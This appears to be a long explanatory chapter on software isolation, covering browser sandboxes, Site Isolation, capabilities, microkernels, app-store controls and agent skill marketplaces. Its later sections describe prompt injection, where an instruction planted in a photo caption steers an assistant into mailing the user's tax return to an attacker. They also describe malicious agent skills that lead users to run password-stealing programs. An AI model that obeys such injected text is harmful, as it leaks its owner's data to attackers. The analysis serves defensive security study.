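To load a page, the renderer sends the page's address to the browser process. The browser process checks that this is a web address and not the address of a file on the user's disk, then fetches the page and passes it back. The renderer interprets the page and draws it as a picture in memory, and the browser process copies that picture into the window. Keystrokes go to the browser process first, and it forwards them to the renderer only if the user is typing into the page. A compromised renderer therefore cannot read what the user types into another program.

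When a user uploads a holiday photo, the browser process displays the file picker and treats the user's selection as permission for the renderer to upload that one file. It records the permission for that renderer only, and the permission ends when the renderer exits. If the renderer could choose the file itself, an attacker who controlled it could upload the user's tax return instead. The user sees no extra security prompt, because they had to pick the file anyway.

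The browser process avoids interpreting risky data even for its own use. To show a site's small icon beside the address, it downloads the image, sends it to a renderer for decoding, and gets back plain pixels.

To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues looked at all the flaws that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched between July 2007 and July 2008. They asked which part of Chromium would have contained each flaw. Of the 54 flaws that let an attacker run code of their choice, 38 (70.4%) would have been in the renderer, where the sandbox would have kept the attacker from the user's files. Another 11 would have been in the browser process. They could not place the remaining five, four of which involved plug-ins.

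This judgement is also retrospective, and the designers made it about their own system using flaws from other browsers. The count is uneven too, because a single Firefox entry could stand for 20 or 30 bugs. Eight of the 11 flaws in the browser process came from passing unchecked input to operating system calls. More sandboxing would not have helped with these, because some component has to make those calls.

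Barth and colleagues also tested the sandbox against one real flaw, which they learned about after building it. A library in the renderer could make the renderer fetch material that a page had no right to see. They wrote a page that exploited the flaw. The browser process blocked access to files on the disk but fetched pages from other web sites as requested, so the sandbox protected the computer from the web but did not protect web sites from one another.

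### The same-origin policy and Site Isolation

The same-origin policy keeps web sites apart. An origin is a combination of protocol, host name and port number. A script from one origin may not read the pages, cookies or stored data of another, so a malicious page in one tab cannot read the user's mail in the next. Pages may still include images, scripts and style sheets from anywhere.

In the original Chromium design, only the renderer enforced the same-origin policy. An attacker who took over a renderer could pose as any web site and obtain every site's cookies and all saved passwords. Barth and colleagues accepted this because the browser process did not parse pages, so it could not distinguish a normal request for another site's image from an attempt to steal data. Blocking all requests to other sites would have broken much of the web.

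By 2018, letting different sites share a renderer process had become harder to accept. People kept far more private data on web sites, and the discovery of Spectre meant that a script might read other data in its own process without exploiting any flaw in the browser. Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, describe how Chrome responded by giving each site its own renderer processes. A site can include several origins, such as mail.example.com and shop.example.com. They isolated sites rather than origins because up to 13.4% of page loads change their origin while running, and separating origins would have broken some of those pages.

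When a news page embeds a payment form from a bank, the browser process works out the site of each frame from its address and loads the form in a renderer locked to the bank's site. The news page's renderer has only a placeholder for the form, and any message between the two renderers goes through the browser process. When a renderer requests cookies or a saved password, the browser process checks which site that renderer is locked to, regardless of the site named in the request. An uncompromised renderer does not request another site's data, so the browser process can treat such a request as a sign of compromise and shut the renderer down.

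Running each site in a separate process does not fully protect its data, because pages may include material from other sites. A malicious page could request the user's bank statement as if it were a picture. The statement would not display, but it would be in the memory of the attacker's renderer. Chrome therefore filters what each renderer receives. The filter withholds a response from another site if it is labelled as HTML, JSON or XML and its opening characters confirm the label.

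The filter lets through any response it cannot reliably classify, which is the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default. Many sites mislabel their scripts as web pages, so a filter that relied on labels alone would block about 20% of responses. Chrome's filter blocks less than 1%.

Reis and colleagues measured how Site Isolation affected memory use and speed on ordinary users' Windows computers over two weeks in October 2018, comparing equal-sized groups with and without it. Total memory use rose by 9 to 13%. The median number of renderer processes grew from 4.4 to 6.2, but each one was smaller. The time until a page first showed content rose by at most 2.25%, although going back to an earlier page slowed down more. In a separate test that loaded a single page in an otherwise empty browser, memory use rose by up to 89%, for a page that needed ten processes. The field test is the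 better guide to normal use, since a browser with several tabs open can share processes between pages from the same site. Site Isolation took five years to develop and required changes to about 450,000 lines of code.

The evidence that Site Isolation helps is partly retrospective. Reis and colleagues found 94 bugs from 2014 to 2018 that had let attackers get around the same-origin policy, and judged that Site Isolation would mitigate them, within its stated limits. They also observed a drop in new reports of such bugs, from nine in the six months before its release to two in the six months after, both of which Site Isolation mitigated. These numbers are small, and they count reported bugs, not attacks. Reports may also have fallen because researchers lost interest in bugs that had become less valuable.

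Images, video and scripts from other sites still enter the renderer, and 14 of the reported bugs let an attacker steal images or other media. Site Isolation also relies on the operating system to keep processes apart, so it doesn't stop attacks that read another process's memory. It doesn't cover software that legitimately works on many sites at once, such as AI browser agents.

According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Chrome has isolated all sites on desktop computers since version 67, but on Android it has isolated only sites that users log into, starting with version 77. The Hacker News (2021) reported that Mozilla was beginning to roll out its own version of site isolation in Firefox. Mozilla had earlier made the browser's clocks less precise to hinder Spectre, but had concluded that only separate processes could provide the necessary protection.

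### The confused deputy

A broker has more authority than the components it serves, so it can become a confused deputy. Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept its compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics about its own use in a file there, so the company had given it permission to write to any file in SYSX, including the company's billing records. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

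Nothing had malfunctioned. The code had been correct until someone gave the compiler an extra right, and Hardy found it surprisingly hard to say what the compiler should have checked. It could have refused file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have refused names in SYSX, but no directory had that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might properly have access to it. Refusing the billing file by name would have left the directory's other sensitive files exposed, along with any added later.

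Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the user's authority for the debugging output and the company's for the statistics, but it had no way to specify which to use when it opened a file. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between the two. Some programs soon turned out to need more than two, and authority over things other than files needed separate treatment.

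### Capabilities

The user had supplied only a name, and the operating system then looked for any authority that would let the compiler use it. A capability removes that second step because it is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. In Hardy's solution, the company gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user supplies another for the debugging output. A user who may not write to the billing file has no capability for that file and so cannot pass one to the compiler. The compiler does not need to check permissions, because it writes each kind of output through the capability supplied for it.

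In Miller and Shapiro's comparison, *cat* needs much less access than *cp* because the shell gives *cat* files that are already open. OpenSSH's monitor likewise passes the child process an open terminal, and Chromium's file picker lets the user choose a file and authorise its use in one action.

Watson, Anderson and colleagues added capabilities to FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, in *Capsicum* (2010). They built on the handles that Unix already returns when a program opens a file. An ordinary handle allows actions its user may not expect, such as changing a file's permissions even when the file was opened only for reading. Capsicum wraps the handle in a capability that lists which of about 60 possible rights the program has, and the kernel checks this list whenever the program uses the capability.

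A program then makes a system call to enter "capability mode", which neither it nor any program it starts can leave. After that, the kernel refuses requests that use system-wide names, such as full file paths, process numbers and network addresses. The photo viewer could open the Photos folder, enter capability mode and keep opening pictures there. It could not open the tax return, because it would have no handle for the file and could not request one by name. Capsicum also rejects all paths that go up to a parent folder, even harmless ones, because two cooperating programs could defeat a subtler check by rearranging folders while the kernel was checking.

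The network monitoring tool *tcpdump* suits sandboxing well because it opens what it needs at the start and then interprets packets from strangers. Its flaws have tended to be in the code that interprets those packets. Watson and colleagues confined it by adding two lines, but a trace showed that it could still read the user's key presses through the terminal and could no longer look up host names. The lookups failed because the library didn't try to open its settings file until it was first used, and by then the sandbox blocked it. They added a few more lines to restrict access to the terminal and had a separate service do the lookups.

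The compression program *gzip* needed 409 extra lines of code to run in a sandbox, about 16% of its size. The sandboxed version at first seemed faster than the original because the programmers had forgotten to pass the user's chosen compression level into the sandbox, so it was doing less work. After they corrected this, the sandbox added a constant 2.4 milliseconds to the running time.

Sandboxing Chromium with Capsicum took about 100 lines of code, compared with more than 22,000 for its Windows sandbox. The numbers differ partly because the operating systems differ in how well they support this kind of separation, and partly because Chromium's developers had already divided the browser before Capsicum was applied. Line counts measure programmers' effort but are a poor guide to how hard a sandbox is to break.

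Capabilities prevent a program from using the wrong authority by accident. They do not stop a compromised program from misusing the capabilities it was given, so someone still has to decide which ones to give it. Designers face the same problem when they apply capabilities to AI agents.

### Dividing the operating system

In Linux, Windows and macOS, nearly all of the kernel runs as a single privileged program, so even a flaw in the driver for an obscure device can give an attacker control of the entire system. A microkernel keeps only the most basic functions in privileged mode and runs drivers, file systems and network software as separate processes that exchange messages.

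Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, estimated how much this would help. They took all 115 Linux flaws rated "critical" by late 2017 and imagined an operating system with the same functions built on the seL4 microkernel. seL4 has about 9,000 lines of code, compared with 26 million for Linux, and its developers have proved mathematically that the code meets its specification. For each flaw, two of the three researchers independently judged what an attacker could still do to a well-written application that used the network, the disk and the screen, and the third settled disagreements. Three flaws had too little public information to classify.

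| Judged effect of the microkernel design | Flaws | Share of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack no longer affects the application | 33 | 29% |
| The same, provided the microkernel is proved correct | 12 | 11% |
| Attacker can only stop a service from working | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker can still read or alter some data | 43 | 38% |
| No improvement | 5 | 4% |

Biggs and colleagues concluded that 96% of the flaws would no longer be critical. That figure includes the 38% that would still let an attacker read or alter data in some service the application uses, so the 57% in the first three rows is a better measure of how often the application's data would be safe. The design would not have helped with a flaw in a phone's touchscreen driver, for example. The driver had access to a connection through which an attacker could replace the software that starts the phone, and so take control before any kernel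 was running.

All of this is expert judgement about a system nobody had built. The researchers assumed an application that encrypts its data and trusts system services as little as possible, and they acknowledged that most existing software isn't written that way. Heiser also helped develop seL4. Heiser (2026) later noted in *seL4* that critical flaws have turned up in commercial microkernel systems, so small size alone doesn't make a kernel safe.

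Messages between processes take longer than calls inside one kernel. Heiser (2025), in *Why change the kernel ...?*, estimated the extra time at about 4% of the processor time in use. This rough estimate multiplies a high rate of system calls by the time seL4 takes to switch between processes.

### Flaws at the new boundaries

The studies of OpenSSH, Chromium and Linux all examined whether dividing the software would have contained flaws in the existing versions. This method cannot be used to count the flaws that the division itself creates. When two parts of a program trust each other, neither has to check what the other sends. Once they are separated, an attacker who controls one part can send the other anything the interface allows.

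In *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (2022), Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues looked for flaws of this kind in 25 popular applications. They chose 36 internal interfaces where developers might put a wall, which gave 39 scenarios. Their testing tool ran each application, altered the data crossing the interface as a compromised component might, and recorded the crashes that followed. It found 629 distinct flaws, and only three scenarios had none. In more than three quarters of the scenarios, at least one flaw let the compromised side write to memory that the wall should have protected.

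In these laboratory tests, the researchers mostly used software that nobody had prepared for splitting into isolated components, and they counted potential flaws rather than attacks. An interface hardened as carefully as the one to OpenSSH's monitor should have fewer flaws. But the tool did not look for leaks of secret data, and in one scenario it exercised only 4% of the interface's functions, so it must have missed some flaws.

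The number of functions in an interface had almost no correlation with the number of flaws in it. The Apache web server calls one of its add-on modules through a single function, yet that interface had 71 flaws, because the server passes the module a structure with more than 75 fields describing its internal state. Isolating the library that the module uses, instead of the module itself, produced less than a fifth as many flaws. The interfaces with the fewest flaws carried data in only one direction. For example, the login program *su* sends messages to a logging library and takes no data back, so a compromised library cannot send it misleading data.

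Bad data could also pass through one component and harm another. In the download tool *curl*, a confined library that handles web traffic passed corrupted values to the main program, which forwarded them to the encryption library and crashed it. The two libraries never communicate directly, so in Miller's terms the first had authority over the second but no permission.

Researchers have often tried to isolate OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, so that the rest of a program cannot read its secret keys. Lefeuvre and colleagues tried isolating the whole library and then only the functions that handle keys. In both cases, a single flaw was enough to extract a key. The isolated functions accept memory addresses from their caller and use their own access to reach whatever is there, much as Hardy's compiler did with file names. Preventing this would require redesigning the interface, not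 just adding a few checks, so that the isolated code keeps its own record of where the valid keys are and refuses any request to treat a key as ordinary data.

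## How walled gardens control what is installed and what it can access

The owner of a walled garden decides whether anyone may install the photo viewer at all. On an iPhone, that owner is Apple. Android phones by default install apps only from Google's Play store, but users can allow other sources. The viewer's developer must pass several checks before the app reaches a phone, and the phone applies more checks while the app runs.

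### Identity, signing and review

The developer first registers with the store. Apple assigns each developer a team identifier, and the developer chooses a bundle identifier for each app (Xing, Bai and colleagues, 2015, *Unauthorized Cross-App Resource Access on MAC OS X and iOS*). Apple checks that no other app has the same bundle identifier, so an impostor cannot publish in Apple's store under the viewer's name. Registration also gives Apple an account to close if the viewer turns out to be malicious.

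A developer can open more than one account, though. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) reports that a publisher of performance and mindfulness apps used at least six accounts on Google's store. If Google had removed the apps in one account, those in the others could have stayed available.

The next check is a digital signature, which lets a phone detect any change to the app's file. Apple signs the viewer after approving it, and an iPhone won't run code that lacks a valid signature. On Android the developer signs the app, usually with a certificate that no one else has verified, and the phone accepts an update only if it is signed with the same key. Both systems prevent an attacker from altering the viewer's code on its way to the user. On Android, though, the attacker can still sign an altered copy with a different key and offer it as a new app outside the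 Play store.

Signatures also depend on the key staying private. Some developers sign their apps with test keys that come with Android's public source code, so anyone can produce an update to those apps that the phone will accept. Kotzias and colleagues found such apps on 1.83 million of the 12 million phones they studied. The Play store doesn't accept apps signed with these keys.

A signature shows who approved a program but not what the program does, which review is meant to check. Apple inspects every app in compiled form and rejects those that steal data or use functions reserved for Apple's own software. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2013), in *Jekyll on iOS*, got a malicious app through this review by deliberately building flaws into its code. The harmful behaviour did not exist until after approval, when the researchers' server triggered the flaws and made the app run its own code in a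 new order. Apple had signed every instruction, so the app still passed the signature check.

On iOS 6, then the latest version, the app could record video, post tweets, read the phone's unique identifier and dial numbers. On iOS 5 it could also send email and text messages. Apple had reviewed the same app for both, so the difference came from the operating system. Wang and colleagues therefore called for more monitoring of apps while they run. They removed the app from the store after downloading it to their test phones, and Apple's statistics showed no other downloads.

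The experiment shows that review can fail in this way, but not that it often does. By mid-2012, Apple had sold 400 million iOS devices, and researchers had found only a handful of malicious apps for them. Review can also fail when the developer is honest. The most widespread malware family in Kotzias and colleagues' data was present on 680,000 phones and had been found in popular Play apps such as the document scanner CamScanner. CamScanner's developers said the malware came from an advertising library.

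### Entitlements, containers and permission prompts

The viewer's developer has to declare which protected resources it will use. Apple calls these declarations entitlements, and its reviewers decide whether to grant them. Android calls them permissions and, according to *50 Ways to Leak Your Data* (Reardon, Feal and colleagues, 2019), leaves the user to judge whether an app needs what it asks for. If the viewer never declared the microphone, an attacker who takes it over can't record the user without also finding a flaw in the operating system. If the developer declared far more than the viewer needs, the attacker benefits from the extra access.

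Once installed, the viewer has a private data folder, which Apple calls a container. On Android, the app's separate user account protects this folder. On an iPhone, all apps from the store share one account, and a policy in the kernel keeps them apart. This separation stops a compromised viewer from opening the mail app's messages, but it doesn't protect anything the mail app saves in shared storage.

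For the most sensitive resources, such as the camera or the user's location, the phone also asks the user for permission, now usually when the app first needs access. If the user refuses, the app should not get access. Permission, once granted, covers all the code in the app. Developers routinely include other companies' libraries for advertising or crash reports, and on Android each library inherits every permission that the user grants the app, so an advertising company whose library is in an app with access to the user's location can get it too.

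Reardon and colleagues tested whether refusing an app permission to read data stops the app from getting it. They ran more than 88,000 apps from the US Play store on instrumented phones and looked for protected data in the traffic sent by apps that had no permission to read it. They then worked out how those apps had obtained the data and searched the whole collection for the same code.

| What apps obtained without permission | Seen doing it | Found to contain the code |
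|---|---|---|
| The phone's own network hardware address, which identifies it | 42 | 12,408 |
| A phone identifier that another app had left in shared storage | 13 | 159 |
| The Wi-Fi router's address, which can stand in for location | 5 | 5 |

Another app read precise locations from the data stored in photographs. A photo viewer could do the same, so permission to see a user's pictures may also let an app see where the user has been.

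The middle column is a lower bound, since automated testing with random taps doesn't reach every part of an app. The last column includes code that may never run. Even the lower figures show that the practice occurred, and some of it came from widely used libraries rather than obscure malware. In Miller's terms, the apps had authority to learn things that they had no permission to read. The remedy is complete mediation, which means checking every route to the data. Reardon and colleagues reported their findings to the US Federal Trade Commission and to Google, which paid them a bounty.

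### Exchanging data with other apps

A picture viewer can't write into the mail app's container, so the operating system offers approved channels for tasks like mailing a picture. On Apple's systems, an app can register a scheme, the opening part of a link, and other apps can start it by opening a link with that scheme. On the Mac, apps can also share stored passwords through the keychain, which lists the apps allowed to use each password.

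Xing and colleagues found that malicious apps could abuse several of these channels. Their test apps passed Apple's review, ran inside the sandbox, and on the Mac obtained passwords for iCloud, email and bank accounts, private notes from Evernote and photos from WeChat. In most cases neither the operating system nor the victim app checked which app was at the other end of the channel, so one app could pose as another.

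They then scanned 1,612 popular Mac apps and 200 iOS apps. More than 88.6% of the apps that used these channels had no protection against the attacks. The iPhone was less affected than the Mac, largely because it lacked some of the Mac's sharing features. Its link schemes could still be hijacked because iOS let only one app own each scheme, whereas Android asked the user to choose when several apps claimed the same one.

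The findings describe systems from 2015, and Apple and the other companies acknowledged them at the time. The particular flaws had a more lasting cause, which was that isolation between apps belonging to the same user was fairly new, and neither Apple nor the developers had made clear which of them should check identities at each channel. Xing and colleagues thought Android was better designed in this respect because it at least let app developers mark a channel as private or require a permission for it.

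### Removal, and attacks that need no app

If a harmful app gets through all of this, the platform's owner can remove it from the store and disable it on phones that already have it. This limits how long the app can do harm but does not recover data the app has already sent out. The owner can also disable a harmless app by mistake. Google has used its Play Protect service to disable apps remotely, and Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, notes that the service's automated detection has a documented record of false positives.

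Removal is less thorough when it depends on the user. Ordinary security software on Android needs the user's approval to uninstall an app, and neither it nor the user can fully remove a preinstalled system app. Unwanted apps can also carry over to a new phone. Kotzias and colleagues traced 4.8% of unwanted installations to restored backups and to tools that copy an old phone's apps to a new one.

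Controls on installation don't stop an attacker from taking over an app that the phone's maker supplied. Wang and colleagues cite JailbreakMe, which took control of early iPhones through flaws in the Safari browser when the user visited a web page. Safari was a valuable target because Apple gave it privileges that other apps lacked, including permission to generate new code as it ran. Pegasus, a commercial spyware program, later took over iPhones through messages that the user didn't have to open. Defence against such attacks depends on the sandbox around the browser or messaging app and the security of the kernel beneath it.

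### Evidence from 12 million Android phones

Apple and Google publish counts of the apps they reject. These counts are weak evidence that store control works, because they leave out the bad apps that got through and both companies earn money from their stores. Kotzias and colleagues studied the apps installed on 12 million Android devices, using records that a security company's customers had agreed to share. The records covered 7.9 million apps between June and September 2019 and usually showed which program had installed each one.

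The study counted an app file as unwanted if at least four antivirus products flagged it on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many such products. This includes aggressive advertising software as well as malware. Over the four months, 18.3% of the phones encountered at least one unwanted app. The figure ranges from 10% to 24% depending on how many products must flag a file.

| Source of the app | Share of all installations | Share of unwanted installations | Unwanted share of its app files |
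|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Backups and phone-copying tools | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Android's package installer, mostly by hand | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| Software from phone makers and carriers | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Web browsers | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 3.8% |

Google's store had the lowest rate of any large source but still delivered two thirds of the unwanted installations, because most apps come from it. Kotzias and colleagues describe other stores as five times riskier, but that ratio counts each app file once, however many people install it. Dividing the second column of figures by the first gives the risk per installation, which was about 2.4 times as high for other stores as for Google's.

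Rates also varied widely around the average. Amazon's store had a rate of 0.7% and the phone maker Vivo's had 0.9%, hardly worse than Google's, while Huawei's had 11.7% and the Iranian store Bazaar had 10.5%. Evidently, a store can be fairly safe without belonging to the maker of the operating system. However, the figures don't isolate the effect of review, since stores in different countries attract different developers and users.

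Software from phone makers and carriers looks much worse when measured per installation than per file. Its rate per installation is roughly twenty times that of Google Play, which Kotzias and colleagues attribute to payments for promoting apps. Many of the phone makers' and carriers' installers have system privileges, so the user can't remove them. Apps installed by hand had about the same rate. The records don't show where users downloaded those files, so the tiny share of installations attributed to web browsers may understate how many came from the web.

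The study has several limitations. Its data are seven years old, all the phones ran antivirus software, and phones in China were underrepresented. VirusTotal had reports on only 13% of the files, and the study treated the rest as clean. The breakdown by source uses only the 24% of installations whose installer the researchers could verify, although the full set gave very similar results. Two of the three researchers worked for NortonLifeLock, which sells antivirus software and so has an interest in the size of the problem.

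Kotzias and colleagues compared their 18.3% figure for Android phones with a study of one large company's Windows computers, 15% of which had encountered unwanted software over four months of 2014. They concluded that Android phones were no better off, despite app isolation and an official store. But both figures count encounters, not how much the unwanted software could access. An unwanted app in Android's sandbox can usually access much less than a Windows program that runs with all of its user's rights.

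### The dispute over openness

A company that decides what may run on a phone can use that control to keep out competitors as well as malware. The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to give other companies free access to the operating system features that the gatekeepers' own services use. A gatekeeper may restrict this access to protect the system's integrity, but only by measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate, and it has to justify them.

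AI assistants have become the main test of how walled gardens control access. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) argues that rival assistants cannot compete equally because their access to Android is restricted, while Google's own AI services have full access. Google replies that giving outside apps system-level permissions would bypass the phone's safety guardrails and risk a security catastrophe, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*.

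Both sides have some evidence. The rates for Huawei's store and Bazaar show what can happen when a store's defences are weak. But store control also serves commercial ends, sometimes through rules that do not keep malware off phones. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), the Commission fined Google €430 million in July 2026 for restricting how businesses on the Play store could direct customers to other, often cheaper, places to buy.

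On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android features to rival assistants. Its *Alphabet specification proceedings* sets out the terms. With the user's consent, a rival assistant will be able to read data that apps have chosen to share, receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen, and carry out tasks in other apps, in some cases by operating them in a hidden window as a person would. Google must provide this in the next major version of Android, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

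For five of the features, Google may demand that an assistant first meet privacy, security and integrity standards:

- operating other apps through the screen
- carrying out tasks that apps offer to assistants
- changing system settings
- searching the data that apps store on the phone
- making suggestions based on what the user is doing

Google must publish the final conditions by May 2027 and decide on each application within four weeks. Independent certifiers can also assess assistants, but Google approves the certifiers. Google can also suspend an assistant if there is consistent evidence of practices that could cause immediate harm to users.

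Wolters Kluwer notes that these five features are nearly the same ones that matter most to a competitor, and that Google will be certifying its own rivals. Some conditions are hard to test, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". The Commission was stricter with Apple in an earlier decision on connecting other companies' devices to iPhones. It held that a gatekeeper may not choose who benefits from access, and that general concerns about security and data protection do not count as integrity. Wolters Kluwer thinks the more likely explanation for the change is that the Commission considers AI assistants riskier than connected devices, which would mean it has accepted part of the platforms' argument.

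An attacker who compromises an assistant that can read and act across many apps gains access to all of them, whoever makes the assistant. Google's Gemini already has that kind of access. Replacing it with a rival leaves about the same amount exposed and changes only the probability that the assistant is compromised. Running both gives attackers two such assistants to target. Certification directly affects how likely an assistant is to be compromised, so much depends on how well the certifiers do their work and whether Google uses the process to delay competitors.

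Google has appealed to the EU General Court, arguing that the order undermines privacy safeguards and creates security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. An appeal does not by itself suspend such an order. Apple faces a separate dispute over the DMA's requirement to allow other app stores. It authorises apps for those stores through notarization, which the Commission was still investigating in July 2026.

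### Marketplaces for agent skills

AI agents now have app stores, with far fewer controls. OpenClaw, released in November 2025, is an agent that runs on the user's computer, where it can execute commands, change files and use the network. Users extend it with skills, which are small packages built around a text file of instructions, sometimes with scripts attached. Most users get their skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that marketplaces for such agents offer more than a million skills.

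VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported in early February that hundreds of the just over 3,000 OpenClaw skills analysed had malicious characteristics. Some of the flagged skills were just carelessly written, with passwords in the code or excessive permissions, but many were deliberate attempts to steal data or install malware. One publisher had released 314 malicious skills, presented as tools for tracking finances, analysing social media and similar jobs.

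Other security companies found comparable rates. Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 of them, about 12%, malicious, according to VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* reports that around 17% of the skills the company analysed that week were malicious. These rates resemble those of the worst Android stores in 2019, although the Android figures include nuisance software and each company used its own definition. Koi linked 335 of the 341 malicious skills it found to one campaign. Without that campaign, the rate would have been about 0.2%, so the high figures mostly reflect how much one determined group could publish before anyone stopped it.

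Malicious skills are hard to catch by scanning files. VirusTotal describes a supposed Yahoo Finance skill that contained almost no code and was not flagged by any antivirus product. Its instructions told users to download and run a program from elsewhere as part of the setup. On a Mac, that program stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. VirusTotal now uses a language model to read a skill's instructions and summarise what following them would do.

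Within days of the report, ClawHub began sending every new skill to VirusTotal. It automatically approves skills that the scan marks safe and shows a warning on suspicious ones (Verma, 2026, *OpenClaw Turns to VirusTotal After Malicious Skills Expose Agent Security Gaps*). Scanning is an improvement, but it is only one of the controls that phone apps face. A skill doesn't run in its own container, so a malicious one can reach practically everything on the computer unless the user has sandboxed the agent.

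Skills also pose a harder version of the review problem that Wang and colleagues exposed with an app that concealed its second behaviour from Apple. A skill can behave differently without concealing anything, because a language model reads its instructions and decides at run time which tools to use. Pirch and colleagues note that the same skill can lead to different actions depending on the model, the task and whatever else is in the context window. A reviewer who tries a skill and sees nothing wrong therefore cannot be sure that it will behave the same way for users.

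Checks on the user's own machine could make up for some of this. In June, VirusTotal (2026) described tools that scan files from inside the agent as it works. By default, the agent keeps working if it can't reach the scanning service, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. Users can turn on strict blocking, but it covers only exact copies of files that VirusTotal has already flagged.

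## How an AI agent joins components that were kept apart

An attacker can take over an AI agent through a malicious skill or through any text the agent reads, including text from a component whose sandbox is working properly.

Suppose the owner of the confined photo viewer also installs an assistant that can read photos, documents and mail, and can send messages. An attacker has already taken over the viewer through its image decoder, but the sandbox still limits the viewer to the Photos folder. The owner then asks the assistant to pick out some holiday pictures and mail them to a cousin.

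The assistant joins the components in three steps. First, it reads data from several of them into one context window, which then holds the pictures and their captions, the cousin's address and perhaps some recent messages. Second, text from any of these sources can affect what the model does. If the attacker has used the viewer to write instructions into a caption, the model may follow them as if the owner had typed them. Third, the assistant acts with the owner's authority over everything it is connected to, so it can open the tax return and mail it to the attacker.

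Each app's protection works correctly throughout.

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer writes a caption in Photos | Allowed | The viewer may change files there |
| Assistant reads the caption | Allowed | The owner asked it to look at the pictures |
| Assistant opens the tax return | Allowed | The owner gave it access to documents |
| Assistant sends a message with an attachment | Allowed | The owner gave it access to mail |

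The link between the caption and the message exists only in the model's context window, which none of these checks covers. An investigator may also miss the link afterwards. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that once injected text has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

In Miller's terms, the viewer still has no permission to read the tax return but has gained authority over it, and the assistant is a confused deputy. Nobody can predict how a language model will respond to every possible text, so a safe estimate of reach has to assume that the assistant will pass along anything it can.

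### The ten components with an agent

Giving an agent permission to read a mailbox adds two arrows to the graph of reach. One runs from the agent to the mailbox, because whoever controls the agent can read the mail, and the other runs back, because whoever controls the mailbox can put text where the model will read it. An agent that reads from ten isolated components can therefore connect each of them to all the others.

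In the earlier example, ten isolated components, each worth 10, gave 0.2 expected compromises a year and an expected loss of 2. Now connect one agent to all ten, and let *q* be the probability that a compromised component manages to steer it. The attacker always gets the 10 that the component itself is worth, and with probability *q* also gets the other 90:

expected loss = 0.2 × (10 + 90*q*)

If *q* is 0.01, the loss is 2.18, and the agent barely weakens the isolation. At 0.5, the loss is 11, the same as for the one-way chain of components. At 1, it is 20, the same as with no walls.

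If the agent is connected to *k* of the ten components, the formula for the loss becomes 2 + 0.2*k*(*k* − 1)*q*, so the added loss grows roughly with the square of the number of connections.

| Arrangement | Loss at *q* = 0.01 | Loss at *q* = 0.5 | Loss at *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent connected to three components | 2.01 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| One agent connected to five | 2.04 | 4 | 6 |
| Two separate agents, each connected to five | 2.08 | 6 | 10 |
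| One agent connected to all ten | 2.18 | 11 | 20 |

Estimates of *q* vary widely. Anthropic reports that on one prompt injection benchmark, attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. The higher figure would give a loss of about 3. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. Attack success rates for most of the defences were originally reported as near zero. When the researchers used adaptive attacks, the rate rose above 90% for most of the defences, which would put the loss above 18.

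The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different models and defences. Neither measures *q* directly, because *q* covers the whole time that an attacker controls a component. An agent that reads a compromised mailbox every morning gives the attacker hundreds of attempts a year, so *q* can be high even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed.

The formula also leaves out attacks that start with the agent. A stranger can try to steer the agent through an email or a web page without compromising any of the ten components. If such text has a 2% chance each year of steering an agent connected to all ten, it adds another 2 to the expected loss, as much as all ten components contribute when they are isolated.

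### Four agents compared with an operating system

In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues at TU Berlin and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy examined OpenClaw and three similar agents. IronClaw is a rewrite of OpenClaw designed for security. Nanobot is deliberately small, with a core loop of fewer than 6,000 lines of code. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw unmodified inside a container.

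They compared each agent with an operating system. The model is like a user, the software that runs it is like the kernel, tools are like system calls, skills are like programs, the context window is like memory, and the agent's files are like the disk. They treated the model as completely untrusted, as Anderson had assumed a hostile user with a legitimate account. They asked whether the surrounding software would still enforce its rules if an attacker controlled all of the model's output.

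The agents compare worst with operating systems in how they handle memory. Under an operating system, programs that run one after another share only what they explicitly pass on. All four agents put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context, where the output of one tool can influence how the agent uses the next.

| Protection in an operating system | What the four agents have |
|---|---|
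| Separate memory for each process | No deliberate equivalent in any of them |
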